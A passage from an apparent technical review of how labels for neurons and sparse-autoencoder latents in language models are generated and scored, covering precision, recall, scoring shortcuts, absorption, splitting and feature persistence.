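To test the idea, they tried to remove each model's ability to identify one class while preserving its ability to identify the others. They selected the neurons with the highest activations for that class (50% of the neurons in BERT and GPT-2, 30% in Llama). They compared setting those neurons to zero on every input with setting each to zero only when its activation fell inside the range for that class. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on AG-News (news stories on four topics) and DBPedia-14 (articles in 14 categories).

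| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges did almost the same damage to the target class as the other method, and less to the other classes. But in Llama the damage to the other classes was still very large, so its ranges did not isolate the concepts. The BERT results provide little evidence either for or against ranges, because the accuracy of its other classes barely changed under either method.

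The averages also hide some cases where ranges did worse than whole neurons. When Haider and colleagues targeted the last of the four AG-News topics in GPT-2, accuracy on the other topics fell by 8.0 points with ranges and 2.4 with whole neurons. The average probability that the model gave to the correct answer on those other topics fell by 51.0 points with ranges and 3.7 with whole neurons. These results contradict their statement that ranges protected the other classes better for every class and model on AG-News.

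The method works less well when ranges overlap. In GPT-2, neuron 480 had partly separate ranges for the four news topics, but the ranges for neuron 675 overlapped completely, so its activation gives almost no information about the topic. Even partial overlap is a problem. If two concepts have bell curves of the same width, with centres two standard deviations apart, about 69% of the second concept's activations fall inside the range for the first. If the two concepts are also equally common and nothing else activates the neuron, an activation in that range comes from the first concept only 59% of the time. The centres would have to be 4.8 standard deviations apart to reduce the 69% to about 1%.

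The formula for the range guarantees high recall but not high precision, because it uses only texts that have the concept. The range will contain nearly all of those texts' activations, but it may also contain activations from any number of other texts. The experiments considered only the classes in each dataset, so a range labelled "sports" among four news topics might also contain activations from recipes or computer code.

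### Why misses are harder to notice

Researchers usually study a latent by reading text on which it is active. If they read enough of that text, including the weak activations, they will find the false alarms. Misses occur where the latent is inactive. In the earlier invented example, the drug-dosage latent had 150 false alarms among 1,500 active tokens and missed 900 of the 2,250 dosage tokens in a sample of 2.25 million tokens. Someone reading tokens at random would find a false alarm in about one of every 10 active tokens, but a miss in only about one of every 2,500 inactive tokens.

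When one latent misses an example, another can also be active in its place. In the text that Bricken and colleagues sampled, the Arabic latent was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-" (roughly "the"), and another Arabic latent was active in exactly those places. When the tokeniser split a character in two, the main latent was typically active only on the second part, and a different latent was active on the first. Because the SAE as a whole still detects Arabic script in such cases, checking the whole SAE would not reveal that the latent labelled "Arabic script" had missed it.

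Bricken and colleagues did not report recall separately, but they gave a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activation and the program's classification over 40 million tokens, which reflects both precision and recall. For two yes-or-no measures of something rare, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall, so with 81% precision, 0.74 would imply a recall of about 68%. This estimate is rough because the correlation also depends on how strongly the latent activates. The correlations for other latents were 0.80 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing data as text. The researchers attribute most of the low base64 correlation to their program, which also counted a different kind of string that had its own latent.

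Templeton and colleagues found recall hard to measure for abstract concepts, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each example, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of all the latents, which shows that the label isn't limited to English. The latents were also active on relevant images, although the SAE had been trained only on text. But the opening of an encyclopaedia article refers to the bridge very clearly, so the check gives little evidence about passing mentions.

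In a July 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson tested recall on ordinary text. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance to each of the four concepts. They then checked whether each latent was active on at least one token in the snippets rated 9 or 10 for its concept. Too few snippets concerned the Golden Gate Bridge to test that latent. The other three were inactive on every token in most of the snippets about their concepts. The brain-sciences latent was inactive on a passage about proteins that inhibit the growth of nerve fibres, the transit latent on a question about tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist-attractions latent on a description of Angkor Wat.

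Other latents in the same SAEs were active on more of the snippets, but they were not always better candidates for the label. The latent active on the most brain-science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of people, which need not be about the brain. The researchers could not interpret the latent active on the most transit snippets. A latent for the history of tourist attractions was active on every tourist-attraction snippet rated 9 or higher, but not on all the lower-rated ones. The researchers concluded that a latent's activations may be related to a concept without fully representing it.

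These results leave it unclear whether the low recall is due to the latent or its label. "Discussions of neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds" is a very broad description. The latent may reliably track something narrower, in which case a narrower label would have higher recall.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* avoids this problem by not using a label. For each latent, the researchers collected 15 short passages that activated it: the ten that did so most strongly, and five sampled from the rest with a preference for stronger activations. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new passages that shared whatever the 15 had in common, then counted how many activated the latent. In early trials they had also given the model an automatically generated description of the latent, and the new passages activated it less often. They suspected the descriptions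 were too general, which fits the doubt about the brain-sciences label.

Of the latents with high interpretability scores, 94% were active on more than half of their new passages. The exceptions were the 82 already mentioned, eight of which were active on none. To check whether the generated text caused the failures, the researchers showed people passages that had failed to activate a latent alongside passages that had succeeded. The judges rated 79% of 62 failed passages as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages that had activated the latent. Most of the failures therefore seem to be real gaps in what the latent covers, although three of the eight latents that scored zero may have done so because their new passages began abruptly with the key words.

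The 94% is much more encouraging than the result for Claude's latents, but the two tests measure different things. The July 2024 update measured how much of a broad human concept a latent covered in ordinary text. The sensitivity study measured whether a latent was active on passages closely resembling ones that had already activated it. For example, a latent that responds only to neuroscience lectures could pass the sensitivity test but fail the one in the July 2024 update.

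The sensitivity study also excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens and latents that often became inactive when the researchers shortened their passages. Only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled latents passed this filter in the SAE that produced the 94%, which has about a million latents, so rare latents and those that depend on long contexts remain largely untested. In a set of SAEs for one model, latents that passed the same filter had an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of imperfect sensitivity is absorption, in which a more specific latent is active in place of a general one.

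The sensitivity study counted any activation above zero as a success. Raising the threshold can only lower that score, because some of the new passages will have activated the latent weakly. The same is true of recall for the Arabic latent. Its 98% precision applies only above an activation of 5, and Bricken and colleagues do not report how much Arabic text activates it that strongly.

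## How written descriptions are made and scored

The usual way to label units in bulk comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They worked at OpenAI and produced a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out how they did it:

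1. Run 50,000 texts through the model and take the 20 that most strongly activate the neuron.
2. Show these texts to GPT-4, with the neuron's activations, and have it write a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give only the description to a second copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, which predicts the neuron's activation on every token of some held-out texts.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

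The result of the comparison is the *simulation score*, which is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predicted ones *â* over all tokens *t*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

A perfect simulator scores 1, and one whose predictions are unrelated to the neuron's activations scores about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so a high score means the simulator predicted the pattern of activations correctly, but not necessarily their strength.

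Neurons are rarely active, so a few random texts might not activate a given neuron. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. It said that each of these descriptions accounts for most of its neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is narrower than the neuron's behavior as a whole. It also warned that a high-scoring description might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the description only records a correlation.

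The mixture of texts makes part of the score easy to get. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested a simple rule on a sample of 400 of these neurons. The rule ignores the description and predicts activity on every token of the first five texts in OpenAI's files, where the strongly activating texts are. It averaged 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. Chen found the rule after looking at the data, and nothing suggests that GPT-4 used the order of the texts. But a simulator that can identify the activating texts can score fairly well without identifying which words matter.

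Bills and colleagues also proposed a causal check: replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the model's output changes. This takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

### Descriptions as claims that can be wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) take a description to mean that the neuron is active on every string the description covers and on no others. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the description.

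The neurons were active on only 64% of the sentences that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the sentences that activated them fitted those descriptions. The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall because it treats the description as a detector of the neuron's activity. The labels swap if the neuron is treated as a detector of what the description names. A neuron described as "color-related words" was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". One described as "days of the week" was not active on one mention of Thursday, but was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

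The researchers searched for activations that the description failed to cover, so the 50% is not an estimate for ordinary text. Still, the simulation score was not a useful guide to the error rates among these 300 neurons. Its correlation with a measure that combines the two rates was −0.1.

Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen with a neuron that is active on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The score in question used five strongly activating texts and five random ones. The activating texts all contain "2000", so the mistake can show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance is

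$$1-(1-0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%.$$

The description can get a perfect score in the other 99.5% of cases. In the researchers' own test, about half the sentences written from the description would contain "2001", and the neuron would fail on all of them.

They then tested whether the neurons had the causal role that their descriptions suggest. For example, a model may correctly complete "The year after 2023 is". If one neuron represented the year, replacing its value with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. This form of patching is called an *interchange intervention*. They found no task on which changing a single neuron had this effect.

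That failure may be due more to the neurons than to the descriptions, since a model can spread a concept over many neurons. Comparing groups of neurons is more informative. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, Huang and colleagues picked groups of neurons by the scores of their descriptions, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, the neurons picked by description had about as much effect as random ones, while those picked by activation had far more. So there were groups of neurons with a causal role, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

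Some of the trouble comes from ambiguous wording. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only toppings, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. Testers have to settle such questions before they can count errors, and they may settle them differently. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium.

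### Detection and fuzzing

Most later scores turn the problem into a series of yes-or-no questions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a good description of an SAE latent should separate the passages that activate it from those that do not, and that simulation scoring neglects the second kind. They propose several cheaper tests, and two of these became standard:

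- In *detection*, a language model reads the description and a passage, and says whether the passage activates the latent.
- In *fuzzing*, the passage comes with some tokens marked, and the model says whether the marks are on tokens that fit the description.

Fuzzing can give a high score to a description that names the right words but omits the context in which the latent activates on them. Such a description tends to score lower on detection if the words are common, because they also appear in passages where the latent is inactive. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

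The description a language model writes for a feature depends on which activating passages it sees. In one study, a model that saw only the strongest examples wrote concise, specific descriptions that failed on weaker activations. Its descriptions covered more when it saw examples from the whole range of activations, but they were sometimes too vague to be useful.

### Too broad or too narrow

In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI gives an example of how a description can be too broad or too narrow. A latent is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because the latent is inactive on most uses of the word. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

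The test passages determine whether a score exposes either fault. Suppose a latent is active on the wording of real contracts and statutes, and its description is "legal text". A judging model is given 100 passages that activate the latent, from across its range, and 100 random web passages that do not. It labels 95 of the first group and 2 of the second as active. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares it gets right in each group, is (95% + 98%)/2, or 96.5%.

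The random passages can be replaced with *near misses*, which resemble the concept but leave the latent inactive. Here they might be a contract that a character signs in a novel, a newspaper report of a trial, or courtroom dialogue from a film. If the judge labels 80 of the near misses "active", balanced accuracy falls to (95% + 20%)/2, or 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The table adds two rival descriptions and a third set of passages. The activating passages in this set all come from the top of the activation range, and most happen to be indemnity clauses.

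| Description | Top examples against random text | Whole range against random text | Whole range against near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal text" | 98% | 96.5% | 57.5% |
| "Indemnity clauses in contracts" | 98% | 65% | 63% |
| "Clauses of real contracts and statutes" | 98% | 94.5% | 87.5% |

All three descriptions look equally good when tested on top examples and random text. Adding activating passages from the whole range shows that one description is too narrow, and adding near misses shows that another is too broad. In the middle column, "legal text" even scores higher than the most accurate description, because the judge sometimes applies the more careful wording too strictly and the random text contains almost no legal fiction, where that wording would make up the loss.

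Even the 96.5% comes from a test in which half of the passages activate the latent, but Paulo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 0.01% of relevant passages activate a typical latent. At that rate, nearly all the activations the judge predicts would be false alarms.

Another way to test whether a description is too broad is to have a model write new sentences from it and check whether they activate the latent. EleutherAI tried this on 300 descriptions of latents in GPT-2 and found that for many of them the sentences did not activate the latent, though the model that wrote the sentences may be partly responsible. The test can also miss a description that is too broad. If a latent activates only on "don't stop" but is described as activating on "stop", a model asked for sentences with "stop" may happen to write mostly "don't stop", and the description will pass.

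Vague descriptions are an extreme case of breadth. The judging prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating descriptions, includes a warning about wording such as "things", "terms" and "important words". Another check is whether the description would fit other latents equally well, a problem that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) addresses. For example, if 50 latents respond to different kinds of legal writing, "legal text" may be true of all of them without helping anyone tell them apart.

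### Where near misses come from

Random text is probably common in these tests because it is easy to collect. EleutherAI acknowledged in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a description is too broad. It suggested taking passages from *neighbours*, latents with similar decoder directions.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model writes a description of each latent from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A second model, from a different developer, then tests the description on passages from separate articles, using up to 50 activating passages from across the range and 50 random inactive ones. A harder test uses up to 50 passages on which the latent is inactive but a similar latent is active.

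Near misses drawn from neighbouring latents cover only distinctions that the SAE already makes. For example, contracts in fiction would enter the pool only if a similar latent were active on them. A researcher who suspects a particular confusion has to write or find passages that test for it. With images, researchers can vary one attribute at a time. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built sets of paired synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, to check whether a latent matched to that attribute responds to the change.

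Recent methods also search for counterexamples while writing the description. Bills and colleagues had already raised scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise the description using the neuron's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists counterexample-guided revision and agents that run their own experiments among current techniques, and says they make a description testable on held-out positives and hard negatives.

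Researchers can also design a pool to test whether a description captures how strongly a feature activates. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the judge sorts 50 documents into bands by activation strength, including a band for inactive documents. A description that fits only the strongest band would score badly.

### How much the test texts matter

A published score usually appears as a single number beside the description, and a reader may take it as a property of the latent. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the score changes with the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the description, and the wording of the description. They scored about 250 latents at a time in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

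To summarise the results they used the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The "within" term is the variation in one latent's score when the conditions change. Values below 0.5 count as poor. These are the estimates for detection, which was the most stable of their four scores:

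| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The model that wrote the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Which latents scored well depended heavily on the choice of texts and little on the description's wording. This was not visible in the average scores, because Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and computer code) while individual latents' scores rose and fell.

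Some of that variation is legitimate, since a description may hold for prose and not for code. But van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. They attribute this to noise in the choice of examples. Researchers therefore need to report the corpus with each score. A difference in scores between two corpora is evidence about the domain only if it is larger than the difference between two samples from the same corpus.

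The texts also determine which latents get a description. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model with an SAE of 131,000 latents per layer, and on average 15% of the latents were never active. With a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active.

The layout of the test passages can reveal the correct answer without the description. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, stores fuzzing tests in which the activating passages are 17-token extracts centred on the strongest activation. Chen took 500 random latents from GPT-2 and applied a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. This rule doesn't use the description, but its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

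The stored tests do not record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. If the marks on inactive passages were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. There is also little sign that the language models took the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. The descriptions may therefore be good, but a score of 0.838 on these passages is not by itself evidence of that. Chen recommends reporting every score beside that of the best rule that ignores the description, and checking that shuffled descriptions score worse. One commercial model passed this check on natural text cut at random places, with a simulation score of 0.331 using the real descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones.

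### Describing what a latent causes

All of these scores measure how well a description identifies what activates a latent, but some latents are easier to describe by their effects. EleutherAI reports one in the language model Pythia that was active on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. It most increased the model's output scores for "her", "she", "herself" and similar words. The description "promotes pronouns for a woman" is clear, but a judge would have difficulty using it to pick out the activating passages.

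Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two output-centred methods for describing a unit and compare them with the usual method of reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. They test whether each description fits the inputs that activate the unit and whether it fits the unit's effect on the output. Combinations of all three methods did best on both tests. The output-centred descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-centred ones, and in some cases the two together suggested a meaning that neither conveyed alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recommend output-centred descriptions for steering, where the user wants to predict the unit's effect.

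To score a description of a latent's effects, Paulo and colleagues generate text with and without an intervention on the latent. They then measure how much the altered text raises the probability that a judging model assigns to the description. They compare only interventions of equal strength, since a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat a few words, which is trivially easy to describe. Latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, which suggests that some seemingly uninterpretable latents have clear effects. A description of effects also has a domain, namely the prompts and intervention strength the researchers used.

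### High scores from untrained models

A description can also be correct and score well without revealing anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE latents scored about as well for randomly weighted Pythia models as for trained ones. They tested models with all weights redrawn from a normal distribution with the original mean and variance, models with all but the embedding and unembedding weights redrawn, and models before any training. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing.

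One control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it occurred, so nothing consistently identified the word. Scores fell to near chance. This is some evidence that the judge wasn't using marking shortcuts of the kind Chen found, because if it had relied on the marks, the control should have scored well too.

A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can find latents tied to one word, and these are easy to describe accurately. SAEs may find such latents because the text already has a sparse structure that random weights preserve, or because the random network adds to that structure. Heap and colleagues consider both explanations, and their toy experiments give some support to each.

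The result gives reason to doubt that a high average score shows an SAE has found something the model learned. The scores did not capture the difference in how closely the latents were tied to single tokens. The result doesn't show that SAEs on trained models find nothing more, a reading Heap and colleagues explicitly reject.

Other evidence limits how far the finding extends. Bricken and colleagues could tell trained one-layer models from random ones by their interpretability scores, which fits the wider gap that Heap and colleagues saw in the smallest Pythia models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on board games, in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that words correspond to concepts more closely than chess moves do. A rare word such as "serendipitous" has a specific meaning by itself, but no single move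 identifies a knight fork, so a random network would have less meaningful structure to pass on from its input.

Intervention scores may be less likely to mislead, since Paulo and colleagues found clearly different scores for a trained and an untrained SAE. But both SAEs were attached to a trained model, so this test differs from the one Heap and colleagues ran. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same procedure on a model with random weights and reporting its score alongside the trained model's, together with some measure of how abstract the latents are.

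## How an autoencoder's training data and size set the limits of its latents

Researchers choose an SAE's training text and number of latents. These choices affect which properties get their own latent, which share one, and which examples of a property a latent leaves out. Some of a label's limits can therefore come from the SAE rather than the model.

### Properties that always occur together

Suppose an SAE's training text contains Arabic script only in poems, and no poems in any other script. The model, which learned from much more text, represents "Arabic script" and "poetry" as two perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1 in every Arabic poem. If the SAE has a separate latent for each direction, its sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. Training favours a single latent that points halfway between the two directions, because it reconstructs the activations equally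 well with a penalty proportional to √2, or about 1.41.

An Arabic news report contains Arabic script but no poetry. The merged latent is half as active on such a report as on a poem, and the SAE reconstructs an equal mixture of script and poetry. A researcher who labelled the latent from its training text could call it either "Arabic script" or "poetry", because no passage in that text would contradict either label.

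If the strengths of the two properties varied independently, one latent could not reconstruct both, so the SAE might learn two. But both latents would be active on the same passages, so a researcher still could not tell from examples in this text which one to call "poetry".

### Rare concepts and small training sets

A concept may also be too rare to get a latent. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Concepts common in the training data nearly always had one. The chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of latents that are ever active. In the largest SAE, *N* was about 12 million, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of a latent. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion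 tokens would need about a billion active latents.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The SAE may still represent the others, because several broad latents can together identify something specific. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to pick out New York City. It is also unclear whether a concept gets a latent because of its frequency in the SAE's training data or in the model's, since the two frequencies were very similar.

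*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recover much of the behaviour of one trained on 500 million, in reconstruction and on several functional tests. But training with more data reproduced the same features more reliably. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a particular latent would reappear after retraining.

Even SAEs trained on the same data can differ in many of their latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialisation. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to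 divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

### General and specialised training text

An SAE with a fixed number of latents will use most of them for common patterns if its training text is broad. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that researchers should therefore train SAEs on the domain they want to study. It reports that SAEs trained on medical text have more specific and more interpretable latents for medicine than Gemma Scope, a public set of general SAEs from Google DeepMind. The medical SAEs also leave little of the activations' variation unexplained, and the paper infers from this that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires. That inference is doubtful if SAEs can reconstruct activations well without reliably finding the same features.

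Researchers can also add specialised latents to a general SAE. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) did this for United Nations debates, and performance on general web text stayed strong. The added latents had relatively low similarity to the original ones, which suggests that the general SAE did not capture some of what was distinctive about the debates.

But specialised training makes the problem of co-occurring properties worse. In a purely medical corpus, every dose is a medical dose, so training does not push an SAE to separate "dose of medicine" from "amount in milligrams". The resulting latent might fit the label "drug dosage" on medical text but also activate on a recipe's ingredient list.

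### Splitting

A concept with one latent in a small SAE may have several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their SAE with 1 million latents, two in the SAE with 4 million, and eleven in the SAE with 34 million. The two larger SAEs also had latents for new concepts, such as a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest SAE.

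Splitting need not make labels wrong. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those with a capital "L". Both are easy to label, and a researcher interested in the letter can use them together. To detect such cases, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best latent for each letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever another latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 is a combined measure of precision and recall that reaches 1 only if both are perfect.)

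A researcher who looked only at the lower-case latent and called it "starts with L" would overstate its domain, but a test on capitalised words would quickly reveal the mistake.

### Absorption

Absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over some of a general latent's examples, is harder to notice because the general label still fits the remaining examples.

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in artificial data with four features, represented by perpendicular directions, and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped activating whenever that rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent took on both directions. Since 5% is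 a fifth of 25%, the common feature's latent now missed one in five occurrences of its feature. As in the Arabic poetry example, this happens because one latent at strength 1.41 adds less to the sparsity penalty than two at strength 1.

"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always known. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", trained a linear probe for each letter, and found the SAE latent most closely aligned with each probe. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it was active on every word that started with S except "short", although the model could spell that word.

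Another latent, 1085, was active on "short" and its variants. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the S probe as latent 6510's, but the latent was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's ability to give the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When the researchers removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect was no longer significant.

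The label "starts with S" therefore omits an exception, and the label "the word 'short'" omits an effect on spelling. Someone who removed latent 1085 to study how the model uses the meaning of "short" would also remove information about the word's first letter.

The exceptions are hard to predict from the label, because they depend on which words have their own latents in that SAE. A detection test is also unlikely to find them, because few of its random inactive passages will contain "short".

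Chanin and colleagues measured how often this happens with the formula

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens with absorption}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

A token counts as absorbed if all the main latents for its first letter are inactive, the probe still classifies it correctly, and one other latent that points partly along the probe's direction has a much larger ablation effect than any other latent. This test probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent is weakly active. The method works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because in later layers the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

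Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including some trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active at a time. This fits the finding in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that latents in larger SAEs were less likely to activate on text similar to their activating examples.

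First letters may not be typical of the concepts that matter for safety, but the same reasoning applies to any general concept with common specific forms. If a large SAE has a latent for phishing emails, its "deception" latent might be inactive on them. A monitor that used only the "deception" latent could then miss a common kind of deception.

A latent can also become inactive when the wording around a concept changes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on a noun, such as "shovel", before and after adding up to five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". The changes in active latents differed substantially from what people would regard as a change of concept. If latents simply listed an object's properties, adding adjectives would only add active latents. In a TopK SAE, though, some losses are unavoidable, because a new latent can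 become active only if another becomes inactive. A label based on plain mentions of shovels may therefore not cover mentions with adjectives.

### Evidence for features that persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that all this variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. They suppose that a model represents a text *x* as

$$f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

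where *aᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *zᵢ* is its strength, and only a few strengths are above zero for any text. They prove that a well-trained SAE with *m* latents, and a suitable limit on how many are active at once, recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j.$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of texts that contain feature *i*, the sum covers all features less common than the *m*-th most common, and *C* is a constant. A larger SAE should therefore keep the common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. SAEs trained on different datasets should share the features that are common in both datasets.

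The theorem assumes that, whenever one feature is present, any other feature has some minimum chance of being absent. It therefore doesn't cover the Arabic poetry example or hierarchies such as "short" and "starts with S". A second theorem covers hierarchies, provided the strengths of the general and specific features vary enough relative to each other. It guarantees latents that are active on nearly the right inputs, but not latents with the right directions. In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, every feature had strength 1, so one merged latent could replace two without any loss.

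To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers. Of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% for gemini-embedding-2 and 69.4% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a match in every larger SAE.

They also compared SAEs trained on five different collections of text, including one of datasets built from Wikipedia and one of the remaining datasets. Depending on the pair, 26% to 59% of latents had a match. Their baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, without encouraging sparsity. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and the median was 1%, so the similarity of the collections alone doesn't seem to explain the matches between SAEs. As the theory predicts, latents that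 were common in both collections were more likely to match.

The researchers used a fairly loose rule, matching two latents if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Few of these matches would arise by chance, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But matched latents could still respond to somewhat different texts. When the researchers instead required a correlation of at least 0.7 between activations, the two figures for persistence across sizes were 59.7% and 66.4%, and the range across training data was 22% to 61%.

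The theory also predicts that a general latent lost through splitting should return in a large enough SAE. For the Gemini model, the researchers followed a latent for text beginning with "a" and measured its recall on four two-letter beginnings:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

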